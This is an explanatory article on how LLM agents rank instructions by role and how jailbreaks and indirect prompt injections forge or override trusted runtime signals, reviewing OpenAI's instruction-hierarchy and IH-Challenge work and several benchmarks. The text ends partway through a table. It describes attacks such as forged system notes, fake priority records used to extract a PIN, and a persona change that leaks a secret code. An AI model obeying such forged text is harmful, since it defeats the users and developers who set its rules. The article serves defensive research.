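# Instruction hierarchy and trusted runtime signals in LLM agents: do they hold against jailbreaks?

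## What an agent's model reads, and who wrote it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a text and continues it. An LLM agent combines such a model with a second, ordinary program called the runtime, also known as the harness or the kernel. The runtime gives the model a task, then runs the tools the model calls (such as a web search, a mail client or a command line) and returns the results until the task is done. The model's information about its task, its user and its limits comes from its training or from the text the runtime assembles for it, which is called the model's context.

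Several parties write the text that an agent's model reads. The developer, the company that built the application, supplies standing instructions. The user types requests, and the tools bring in web pages and emails from strangers. The runtime also adds text, such as how much of a budget remains, what the date is, and which actions are off limits. Such an addition is a control signal, text or a marker that steers the model and that neither the user nor a tool wrote. Designers count on the model to give a control signal more weight than a sentence in an email. It is easy to check whether the model does this when everyone cooperates, but much harder to guarantee it when someone tries to forge the signal or persuade the model to ignore it.

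### One step of an agent

Suppose a firm runs a calendar assistant, and a user asks it to enter the appointment from her clinic's latest email. The model cannot open a mailbox, so it writes a request to the mail tool in a fixed format. The runtime then stops the model, runs the tool, adds the email to the context and starts the model again on the whole text. The model keeps nothing between these calls. *Quine* (Ke, 2026), which describes one such runtime, calls the model a "stateless cognitive oracle" that needs its entire context on every call. When the model decides what to enter in the calendar, that context might hold the following.

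| Order | What the text holds | Who wrote it | Role label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The date and a setting for reasoning effort | The company that runs the model | system |
| 2 | House rules (edit the calendar, never forward mail) and a list of tools | The developer | developer |
| 3 | The request about the appointment | The user | user |
| 4 | The call to the mail tool | The model | assistant |
| 5 | The clinic's email | Whoever sent it | tool |
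| 6 | A note that four turns remain and that this session may not send mail | The runtime | varies |

The labels in the last column come from harmony, the message format OpenAI used to train its open-weight gpt-oss models. A role is the label that identifies a message's writer. When instructions conflict, harmony ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The instruction hierarchy is this ranking without the assistant role, which labels the model's own messages. Laboratories train their models to follow the hierarchy with examples of conflicting instructions.

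Vendors define roles differently. Harmony's developer message is what most people call the system prompt. In the request format that Anthropic's *Task budgets* illustrates, a tool result is sent in a message with the role "user", and a separate type field distinguishes it from what the user typed. Harmony has no role for the runtime, so messages from the runtime must use another role, and the last row of the table has no fixed label.

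### How roles become tokens

Models read tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, often a word or part of one. To convert a list of messages into tokens, the runtime applies a chat template, a fixed set of formatting rules. The template wraps each message in special tokens that mark where it begins and ends. These tokens have reserved numbers that ordinary text cannot produce.

In harmony, the request in the third row begins with token 200006, which opens a message. The word "user" follows, then token 200008, which ends the header, then the request in ordinary tokens, and finally token 200007, which closes the message. The clinic's email is wrapped the same way, with the mail tool's name in place of "user". The tool call between them ends with a different token, 200012, at which the runtime stops the model and fetches the mail. All six parts are joined into one long sequence of numbers.

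If the user types the characters of an opening marker and the word "system" into her request, the typed marker becomes punctuation and fragments of words, because the software converts the contents of messages to tokens before it adds the real markers. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), a guide from the security company HiddenLayer, gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose template differs slightly from harmony. An opening marker, the word "system" and a separator make three tokens when the template adds them and thirteen when they arrive as plain text. The two versions share only the token number 17360, which stands for "system", because the role name is an ordinary word in both.

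A model could work out who wrote a piece of text by looking back to the most recent special token and reading the role word that follows it, a rule Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. A very small two-layer network could apply this rule. Typed copies of special tokens cannot defeat it, but they do fool many models, which evidently do not rely on the rule alone.

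Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would depend on the software around it. Yeung's three-token figure comes from a tokeniser with special tokens switched on. If a developer joins all the messages into one string and tokenises it in that mode, any marker text the user has typed becomes a genuine marker. The markers also identify only the channel a text came through. If the user pastes a stranger's letter into her request, the letter gets the label "user". If the runtime appends its note about the remaining turns to the email, the note gets the mail tool's label, which has the lowest rank.

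### Kernels, memory warnings and budgets

In operating systems, the "kernel" is the core program that manages memory and devices for other programs. *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) applied the term to language models in a proposal named AIOS, which treats the model as the kernel, its context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once) as memory, external storage as files, tools as devices and agents as applications. MemGPT, a system from the same year, instead treats the model as the processor and has an ordinary program around it manage the memory. Later writers on agent security usually use "kernel" for something like this surrounding program, but Ke uses it for the actual kernel of the computer's operating system, so "runtime" is the clearer term.

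*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) also describes an early and very clear control signal. The program tracks how full the context window is. At a first threshold, 70% in the paper's example, it inserts a system message warning of "memory pressure" so that the model can copy what it will need into storage. At a second, 100%, it replaces a batch of older messages with a summary. The removed messages stay searchable, but a model that did not act on the warning no longer has them in its context.

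GPT-4's accuracy on questions about earlier conversations rose from 32.1% with a summary of those conversations to 92.5% with MemGPT. These tests measured memory in a cooperative setting, so they don't show what happens when someone fakes a warning. Packer and colleagues mention in passing that the model receives its whole main context, warnings included, "concatenated into a single string".

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), a study of memory in long-running agents, quotes a MemGPT-style warning that begins with the words "System message" in square brackets. This label is plain text, so anyone who can get text into the context can write it. After every tool result, most agents in the study also see how many of their 30 turns remain, and before the last turn they receive a note telling them to answer immediately and call no more tools. A web page containing a similar instruction would reach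 the model a few tokens away from the genuine count. If the model treated it as genuine, the agent would stop work early.

Commercial systems routinely send signals of this sort. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, receive their total token budget in the system prompt and an update after each tool call (for instance, 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used). Several newer models, including Opus 5.5, can instead receive a running countdown for a whole task, from a total that the developer sets. Anthropic describes this task budget as a soft hint, which the model may overrun if stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. A separate setting, max_tokens, cuts off the output of each request at a set limit. An attacker might persuade a model to ignore its task budget, but couldn't get it to exceed max_tokens, because the model doesn't control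 that limit.

System prompts also often include dates. Anthropic's *System prompts* shows the current date in the prompt for Claude's own apps. OpenAI adds text to the prompts of developers who use its models through the API, and some of them have objected. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster writing on the company's behalf confirms that OpenAI appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff for GPT-4o mini, because the model made more mistakes about the past year without it. The blogger Willison (2025) presumed that a hidden prompt in the GPT-5 API outranked his own instructions, and asked for it to be documented.

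Such additions can conflict with a developer's instructions even without an attacker. A developer in the thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* told four models to behave as though it were February 6, 2026. GPT-5 mini answered February 12, explaining that the system message and the developer's instruction conflicted and that it followed the system message. That is correct under OpenAI's published order of priority, but the developer marked it as a failure. GPT-5.2 answered February 6 and reported no conflict, perhaps because it ranked the two differently or because its prompt contained no added date. One answer per model is only anecdotal evidence, but GPT-5 mini's answer illustrates how a working control signal overrides even a developer who doesn't want it to.

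Besides budgets and dates, runtimes send the model safety reminders and permissions, such as which tools it may use from now on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds reminders to the conversation as it works. A forged budget is fairly harmless and may waste a user's afternoon, but a forged permission can lead the agent to send that user's mail to a stranger.

Where a runtime puts such text in the context therefore matters. System instructions for Claude traditionally sat in one field ahead of the whole conversation. Editing that field mid-conversation makes the service reprocess everything after it, at extra cost, so it is a poor place for a reminder that changes from turn to turn. On May 28, 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 became the first Claude model to accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock invoke prompt caching incident*. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation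 system messages* recommends them because Claude treats a user message as the end user's words and a system message as the operator's, which take precedence. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* also lists system messages that apply to a single turn, meant for reminders.

A signal sent this way uses a trusted channel, a part of the context that only the developer or the runtime should be able to write. If the same reminder appears at the end of a tool result, its wording is the only evidence that it is genuine.

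### Two attackers

The first attacker is the user. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make the model break rules set by the developer or by the company that trained the model, both of which have more authority than the user. The user is a legitimate participant in the conversation, reads every answer, and can rephrase the request, invent a fictional setting or keep asking.

The second attacker is a third party who never writes to the model directly. In an indirect prompt injection, this person plants instructions in something the agent will read through a tool, such as a web page or the clinic's email. The planted text has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, and the attacker often cannot see what effect it had. Here the user is the victim, and the user's instructions are among those the attacker wants to override.

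A defence against jailbreaks typed by the user may not work against instructions planted in tool results, or vice versa. For example, filtering tool results doesn't block a jailbreak that the user types. A model that reliably ranks the user above tools will resist a planted instruction only while it correctly identifies the instruction as coming from a tool.

### Forgery and override

Either attacker can defeat a control signal by forgery or by override. In a forgery, the model mistakes the attacker's text for a message from a more trusted source. For example, the email might contain a passage formatted like a message from the user, or the user might write a passage formatted like a note from the runtime. Forgeries like these, in which text in one role imitates another role, are called role spoofing. In an override, the model correctly identifies who wrote each message but still complies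 with the attacker. For example, it might recognise the runtime's note as genuine but follow the user's objection instead.

Edelman and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They write that many attacks try to get the model to ignore or forget the instruction hierarchy, whereas role spoofing exploits the hierarchy by making an instruction seem to have a higher rank than it does.

These failures need different repairs. A label of origin that no one could copy and no model could misread would end forgery. It would not make a user who argues in her own name any less dangerous, because she never disputed where the note came from. A model that obeyed every runtime note without exception would not be moved by argument, but anyone who could produce a convincing fake would control it completely. Training for obedience alone can therefore leave a system worse off if the labels are easy to copy.

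Perfect obedience would be undesirable, because some instructions are meant to be changeable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, on the company's document of intended behaviour, separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can change, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default policy against abuse. So a model has to judge which instructions can be changed and by whom. Dropping an instruction counts as an override only when the source of the request had no authority to change it.

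Forgeries and overrides can be hard to tell apart from a model's behavior alone. Suppose the user writes that the administrator has lifted the ban on sending mail, and the model sends the mail. This was a forgery if the model attributed the sentence to the administrator, and an override if it recognized the sentence as the user's unsupported claim but gave in anyway. The model's action is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to look at its reasoning or internal activity to tell which occurred.

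### Counting successful attacks

Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. The choice of denominator makes a great difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 100, that is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, but a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against a user who can keep trying.

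An attack's success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. Edelman and colleagues tested forged user messages in AgentDojo, an environment in which an agent does office work while attackers plant instructions to divert it. They let the attacker put any text into a tool result. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the malicious tasks requested in forged messages and 28.6% of the same tasks when the real user asked for them, so the low attack rate doesn't show that the model resisted the forgery. It seems to have refused tasks because of what they were, and the forged message had about as much authority as a real one.

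### One stream for instructions and data

Operating systems do not have this problem in the same form. In Ke's system, each agent is a separate process, and the computer's memory hardware stops one process from reading or writing another's memory. The agent's mission arrives as a program argument, which nobody can alter afterwards, and the material to work on arrives through a separate input. When the runtime calls the model, it puts the mission in the system prompt, announces the material in a user message and returns whatever the tools read as tool results. Ke matches this arrangement to the ranking that models learn in training. From there on, the separation depends on the model's learned behavior rather than on hardware, a difference that the kernel analogy leaves out.

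The model processes the mission, the runtime's note and the stranger's email as tokens in one sequence, through the same network. No built-in check raises an error when part of the email starts to act as an instruction. The model must learn to tell the runtime's signal from an attack, and ordinary conversations are poor training data for this because several rules fit them equally well. Edelman and colleagues point out that a model could identify the source of text by its special tokens or by its style, assuming that short requests come from users and structured data from tools. The two rules almost always agree in honest text, but they give different answers when an attacker writes a tool result that reads like a user's request.

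## Training a model to rank its instructions: OpenAI's instruction hierarchy and IH-Challenge

Training a model to rank instructions requires conversations with conflicting instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI produced such conversations for *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which gave the hierarchy its name. They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, because instructions on a web page could control a model as effectively as the developer's could. They ranked the system message highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. At the time, the application's developer wrote the system message. OpenAI has since reserved the system role for itself and added a developer role beneath it.

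Wallace and colleagues distinguished lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher ones from those that conflict with them, because a model that ignored everything below the top level would resist injections but be of little use. For example, a developer's car salesman bot should answer in Spanish if a user asks, but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to give the response it would give to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if no sensible answer remained.

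The OpenAI researchers treated every instruction found on a web page as incompatible, a simplification they hoped to refine later. They trained a separate model to write injections that misled the original model, then planted these in search results. To test whether the training would generalize, they left out injections through tools other than the browser, attempts to extract a password, and all jailbreaks.

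Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a copy trained only on general capability data. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, their largest gain, and gains on attacks left out of training reached 34%. Writing the ranking into the system message without the special training protected the model much less. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than it looks, because the paper's appendix describes the jailbreak texts as part of the system message. If that description is accurate, the model can't have resisted them by ranking the user's instructions below the system message.

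The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two of the tests, one of them made up of innocent questions about the system message. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

In one of the published successes, a user's message contains a forged system note in brackets that exempts the conversation from the usual rules, then asks for a password that the real system message protects. The comparison model revealed the password, while the trained model refused. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows that system notes typed by users were part of the problem from the start.

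### Levels of authority in the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the ranking in more detail. The table follows the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, but neither entry mentions a change to the ranking.

| Level | What carries this authority | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
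| System | OpenAI's system messages and some sections of the Spec | Root |
| Developer | Developer messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root and system; developers can also change the defaults |
| User | User messages and some defaults in the Spec | Any higher level; users can also change the defaults explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults of tone and style in the Spec | Any higher level, even by implication |
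| None | Tool outputs, the model's own messages, quoted text, files, images | Not applicable, unless a higher level lends them authority |

To answer a request, the model should collect the instructions in the Spec and every instruction in plain, unquoted text in the system, developer and user messages. It should then discard any that conflict with the letter or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. The rule about later messages gives attackers a reason to forge system messages, because a forgery that the model took for real could replace the original by coming after it.

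Root rules limit what an attacker can gain by forging a system message. Until September 2025, the top level was called Platform and had the same authority as system messages. OpenAI has since renamed it and moved it above them. In one of the Spec's examples, a system message says that the model is in a special testing mode and should ignore all safety policies, and the correct response is still to refuse. But the root level protects only the rules OpenAI has put there. A firm's ban on sending mail is a developer instruction, so a convincing forged system message could lift it.

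OpenAI also says that lower-ranked content should not override a higher-ranked principle or change how the model interprets it, whether that content is a command to forget the principle, a moral appeal, or an argument about what the principle means. This also applies to the model's own earlier messages, so a user who has talked the model into one concession should not be able to use it as a precedent.

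By default, the model should treat tool outputs and quoted text as information and not obey instructions inside them. Quoted text includes anything in quotation marks, in a data format such as JSON, or in a dedicated "untrusted_text" block, which OpenAI recommends that developers use where it is available. A higher-ranked message can give such text authority, explicitly or implicitly. When a user asks a coding agent to build a feature, the agent should generally follow the project's README file and its AGENTS file, which holds notes for coding agents. The agent should trust an AGENTS file in the working directory more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and it should not trust a random web page at all.

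Under the Spec, a note that a runtime appends to a tool result therefore has no authority of its own, even if it is genuine. A developer could give such notes authority by telling the agent, in a developer message, to obey them. But unless the model can tell real notes from copies, anyone who can imitate them also gains authority, so it is safer to send the notes themselves in developer messages.

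OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for model behaviour, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. In OpenAI's own evaluation, which covers the whole Spec and not only its ranking of instructions, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### The feasible-set rule

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a training set that OpenAI built to bring models closer to this ranking and released in March 2026. They define correct behaviour as a rule about sets of responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Go through the roles from the highest to the lowest, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. Then:

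- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does.

Suppose the system message requires every reply to be valid JSON. B₁ is the set of all valid JSON replies. The developer requires the word "kiwi" in every reply. Plenty of JSON replies contain that word, so B₂ is the set of JSON replies with "kiwi" in them. The user asks which fruit has the most vitamin C and wants the answer in plain prose, with no JSON. No reply in B₂ meets that request, so the intersection is empty and B₃ is the same as B₂. The model should reply in JSON that contains the word "kiwi".

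If she had asked for fewer than thirty words instead, some replies in B₂ would have qualified, and the model would have had to choose one of them. A refusal would have broken the rule by ignoring an instruction the model could have followed.

Read strictly, the rule discards a little too much. Cᵢ covers everything a role asks for, so when the user's demand for prose empties the intersection, the rule discards her question about fruit as well. The Model Spec avoids this by discarding instructions one at a time.

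Each step either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. If the model has attributed every instruction to the right role, nothing the user writes can readmit a reply that the system message has excluded. A forgery breaks that condition because text typed by the user ends up in C₁. In an override, the model attributes every instruction correctly but gives a reply outside the final set.

### Tasks that a short program can grade

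A model can rank its instructions correctly and still break a system message's rule. If the rule involves a hard puzzle, for example, the model may fail to solve it. Guo and colleagues therefore chose instructions that are easy to follow and stay easy under attack. Otherwise an attacker could win by turning a small counting task into one with thousands of words.

They also wanted a short Python program to grade every reply. Many researchers use another language model as the judge, but judges make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Guo and colleagues show two such mistakes. In one, the system message required a label in lower case and the attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly kept to lower case, but the judge ruled that the attacker had won.

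The remaining risk was that a model would learn shortcuts. A model that refuses whenever a password comes up will never leak one, so it will score well on password tasks without having learned to rank instructions. To prevent this, IH-Challenge varies its tasks and includes a family in which refusal counts as failure.

| Task family | What the model has to do | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
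| Single-constraint | Keep one of 19 kinds of simple rule, such as replying only in JSON or guarding a PIN | The model breaks the rule |
| Multi-constraint | Keep two to six such rules at once | The model breaks any of them |
| Input-conditioned | Read a message and report on it in a strict format, for example by naming the latest city it mentions | The answer or its format is wrong |
| Anti-overrefusal | Answer a harmless request that the attacker has reworded to look forbidden | The model refuses |

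A language model drafted each task as a skeleton containing the higher-ranked instructions, a blank lower-ranked message for the attacker to fill in, a grading program, and sample replies that should pass or fail. Automatic tests removed skeletons whose programs graded the samples incorrectly, and a manual review followed. Because the attacker can write only in the lower-ranked message, the higher-ranked instructions alone determine what counts as a pass, and the grading program stays valid for any attack.

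### The training loop

During training a second model, the attacker, fills in the blank. It has no safety guardrails and its weights never change. It receives the higher-ranked instructions and the goal of getting the model in training, called the defender, to violate them. With a fixed budget of tool calls, it then works in a loop:

1. It proposes a lower-ranked message.
2. It calls an evaluation tool, which puts the message into the blank, runs the current defender on the whole conversation, grades the reply and returns the result with some diagnostics.
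3. It revises the message in the light of that result, perhaps with a new strategy, and tries again.

When the attacker stops or the budget runs out, the attacker's last message goes into the blank, and the conversation becomes a training example. The defender then trains on these examples through reinforcement learning. It answers each conversation several times, the Python program scores each answer, and an update to the defender's weights makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Guo and colleagues mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so the model would not lose other skills.

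The attacker learns nothing from one example to the next, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues contrast this with a similar 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues, which used attack texts fixed in advance.

### Before and after

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way to produce GPT-5-Mini-R, an internal OpenAI model. They measure robustness as the share of conversations in which the reply follows the highest-ranked constraints despite a conflict. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some individual scores rose and others fell, as the selection below shows (higher is better).

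| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection set | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests in the style of IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests from TensorTrust, a prompt injection game | 0.91 | 0.90 |
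| Chat win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training made no difference to how well models prioritized system messages over developer messages, and Guo and colleagues do not explain why. This matters a good deal for runtime signals, because a note about a budget or a date, sent in the system role, sometimes has to override what the developer wrote. The added date did so when GPT-5 mini told a developer that it was February 12.

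The model also became somewhat less pleasant to talk to, as its win rate and preference scores fell. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper, lists these falls under the heading "No capability regressions", which is a fair description of the science and mathematics results, where scores barely moved, but not of win rate and preference.

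Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the anti-overrefusal tasks. It was slightly more robust, at 95.7% against 94.1%, but worse overall, because its score on harmless requests dropped from 95.0% to 83.1% and its helpfulness in safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The most encouraging result for control signals comes from a test of written safety policies. Guo and colleagues put a policy on the relevant content, such as harassment or personal data, into the system message and ran the model on difficult conversations modelled on real use. They report that unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% while helpfulness improved. GPT-5-Mini-R was safer than GPT-5-Mini even when both had the same policy, so the training seems to have given genuine text in a trusted channel more weight.

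The IH-Challenge paper also tests a "sandwich" defence, in which the system repeats the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one, as a runtime might repeat a house rule after a long tool result. This made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. The defences tested on GPT-5-Mini-R added little robustness and reduced its capability more, and some made it both less robust and less capable.

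### Attackers who adapt

Fixed test sets make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attacks weren't written to beat it. Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people across the United States to attack the models on the 19 task types and refine their attacks as they went. Each pairing of a system with a task type usually carried a $510 bounty, split among everyone who broke it. Workers therefore earned more for breaking hard pairings, and less if they shared a successful attack with others.

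| System under attack | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with an output monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Guo and colleagues report this as a rise in robustness from 63.8% to 88.2%. The output monitor is a second run of the same model that checks each reply for violations, and any attack it catches counts as failed. The improvement is substantial, since the workers succeeded less often despite trying harder. Still, they succeeded on more than one task in nine, though only four in a thousand attempts worked. They also attacked the kinds of rule the model had trained on, so it is unknown how well GPT-5-Mini-R would defend an unfamiliar rule against people this persistent.

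Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against GPT-5-Mini-R. The attacker was a version of GPT-5 that they had trained not to refuse, and they rewarded it each time it made GPT-5-Mini-R break a rule. They kept GPT-5-Mini-R fixed, as a model is in deployment while attackers keep learning. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training, more slowly when the monitor was on.

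### The fake system message

One of the held-out tests directly measures resistance to forgery, using an attack that Guo and colleagues call Impersonation. A lower-ranked message contains a fake system message that gives authority to the attacker. Their example is a user message written to look like a record of the conversation so far. It lists invented system instructions, each with a priority number, gives the real system message a lower number, and includes an instruction to disclose a PIN that the real message protects.

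All of this is ordinary text inside a genuine user message, so the special tokens around it still mark it as the user's.

Guo and colleagues report significant gains after training, both on this test and on two other sets of held-out attacks, one written by a model and one by people. That is encouraging because training the model to obey system messages did not make it more likely to obey this kind of counterfeit.

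I would be careful about reading more into it, for reasons that lie in the design of the test.

The grader checks only whether the PIN or some other forbidden text appears, so a model would pass if it recognised the forgery, or if it believed the forged record but had learned never to give out a PIN. The fake instructions in the printed example also argue at length that disclosure would not be a violation, and they forbid the model to refuse. A pass or a failure therefore does not show which part of the text the model resisted or fell for.

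Although these attacks were new to GPT-5-Mini-R, it may have seen many fake messages based on the same idea in training. The training attacker had instructions to explore many strategies, and writing a fake system message is an obvious one. Both of the attacks that Guo and colleagues print to illustrate the judge's errors have role labels such as "User:" typed into a single message.

The counterfeit is also conspicuous. Real runtime notes are short and dull, and tend to repeat the same wording. An attacker who copied one exactly and planted it where the runtime normally puts its own notes in a tool result would give the model much less reason for suspicion. The Impersonation test includes no genuine runtime note, so it can't measure how well a model tells real notes from fake ones.

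### What the simple tasks leave out

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and limited in variety because a program has to be able to grade them. They rely on the model applying what it learns to harder cases, and the results on safety policies and prompt injection suggest that it does to some extent.

Runtime signals differ from these tasks in scope and timing. A program can check from a single reply whether the model kept to JSON, but a signal such as "this session may no longer send mail" applies to everything the agent does from then on, and it may arrive halfway through the work. None of the task families tests a permission that the runtime withdraws mid-job. Other tests have a similar gap. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a later test of conflicting instructions, criticises the earlier IHEval for using prewritten tool calls and results, whereas a real agent chooses its own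 tools and acts on an environment that changes.

The need for an objective grade also excludes most of the judgement that the Model Spec requires. A short program can't check whether a user meant the agent to obey an odd postscript in an article she pasted, or how far a README file should guide the agent.

Better training could also make a model more likely to ignore genuine runtime notes that arrive in low-ranked places, such as tool results. The training rewards a model for ignoring lower-ranked text that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. Suppose the user has asked for a thorough search, and the runtime appends a note to a tool result telling the agent to stop. Under the hierarchy, the model should ignore the note and keep searching. Guo and colleagues did not test for this effect.

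A grader that is given only the replies also can't determine why the model gave them. One reason OpenAI gives for its models falling short of the Spec is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. GPT-5-Mini-R may likewise have learned what attacks usually look like instead of checking which role a message came from.

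## System messages against persistent attackers: benchmarks, red teams and published failure rates

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o mini in 2024, it listed the instruction hierarchy among the model's safety improvements. Soon afterwards, the security researcher Johann Rehberger spent a weekend testing it and published the results on his blog, Embrace The Red, as *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. He gave an assistant a secret code and rules never to reveal the code or the system message. One user message gave the assistant a new identity and extracted the code through a table of letter substitutions. Another extracted the whole system message by presenting the request as a change of data format. Neither message claimed to come from the developer, so these look like overrides rather than forgeries.

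Rehberger noticed some progress. The new identity faded in later turns, although sending the same message again seemed to make it stick. He also pointed out that training on roles doesn't solve a common problem: developers often paste untrusted text into a system or user message, which gives it the same priority as the rest of that message. He concluded that system instructions are "not a security boundary". He gave no success rate, so his demonstrations show that a system message can be overridden but not how often.

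### Conflicts without an attacker

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often models obey the system message when an ordinary user request, with no attack in it, contradicts it. They combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words". For each task and pair, they put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, which made 1,200 conflicts. A program checked which rule each reply obeyed.

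When given a single rule, the six models in the study followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the system message's rule conflicted with another, they followed only the system message's rule far less often. Averaged over several ways of arranging the prompt, the rate ranged from 9.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29.9%, and GPT-4o, which is larger than GPT-4o mini, reached 40.8%. GPT-4o's best result was 63.8%, on short prompts with an added sentence telling it to always follow the system's rule.

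Some failures here were replies that followed neither rule, such as those that mixed two languages. In the simplest setup, GPT-4o remarked on the contradiction in 12.0% of its replies. In those replies, it followed the user's rule alone 0.7% of the time and neither rule 51.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B followed the user's rule in half of the conflicts it remarked on. Geng and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's behaviour to OpenAI's hierarchy training, which is plausible.

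All six models also tended towards lower case and more than ten sentences when both rules were in the user message. A system message that requires what a model already tends to do will therefore appear to have more authority than it has. Similarly, an agent that stops after a runtime note to stop may have been about to stop anyway.

These results all concern single exchanges, formatting rules and models from 2024. In OpenAI's later tests of conflicts between system and user messages, GPT-5-Mini scored 84% even before its IH-Challenge training.

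Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), at Berkeley, found an average of 5.1 checkable rules per system message in a collection from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where users publish their own assistants. They turned 14 of these system messages into a test called RealGuardrails. In 239 handwritten cases, the user's request either fits the system message or plainly conflicts with it. For example, an assistant that writes sales emails should decline to write to Tim Cook about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. GPT-4o declined, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. Another 504 cases put 5 to 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, between the system message and the reply. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the researchers' own labels on 94% of a sample.

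In a separate stress test, Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules to the prompt of an adventure game. The pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the rules accumulated, even without conflicting instructions or an attacker. This is a reason to worry about runtimes that keep adding reminders, since each one is another rule for the model to keep track of.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did well when it only had to find the relevant rule in a long context, but improved less on tests where it had to resolve a conflict. DeepSeek's R1 did poorly throughout. Its published chat template puts the system message at the front of the conversation with no token identifying it as one, so the model has little indication that the text outranks the user's.

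Newer models score better on RealGuardrails. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-Mini scores 0.82 on the handwritten cases and 0.88 on the distracting ones. IH-Challenge training raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.95.

Mu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of replies, one that followed a realistic system message and one that violated it. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 4.24% to zero. Several other defences of the period had reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured with attack texts written before the defence existed.

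### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve such defences, adapting their methods to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Their automated attacks all run the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result, keeps the best candidates and writes new ones from them. In the reinforcement learning version, an attacker model with no safety training gets five tries per session and sees the output and score after each. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights, using 32 sessions for each case. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites a pool of candidates without any change to its weights, using up to 800 queries to the target. The team used a third method, which calculates which token changes would help, on only one defence.

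The team fitted its attacks to each defence by changing what the attacker received. It gave the reinforcement learning attacker the method section of the paper that described the defence. When the defence was a detector, it gave the search attacker the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

| Defence | Intended mechanism | What got past it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
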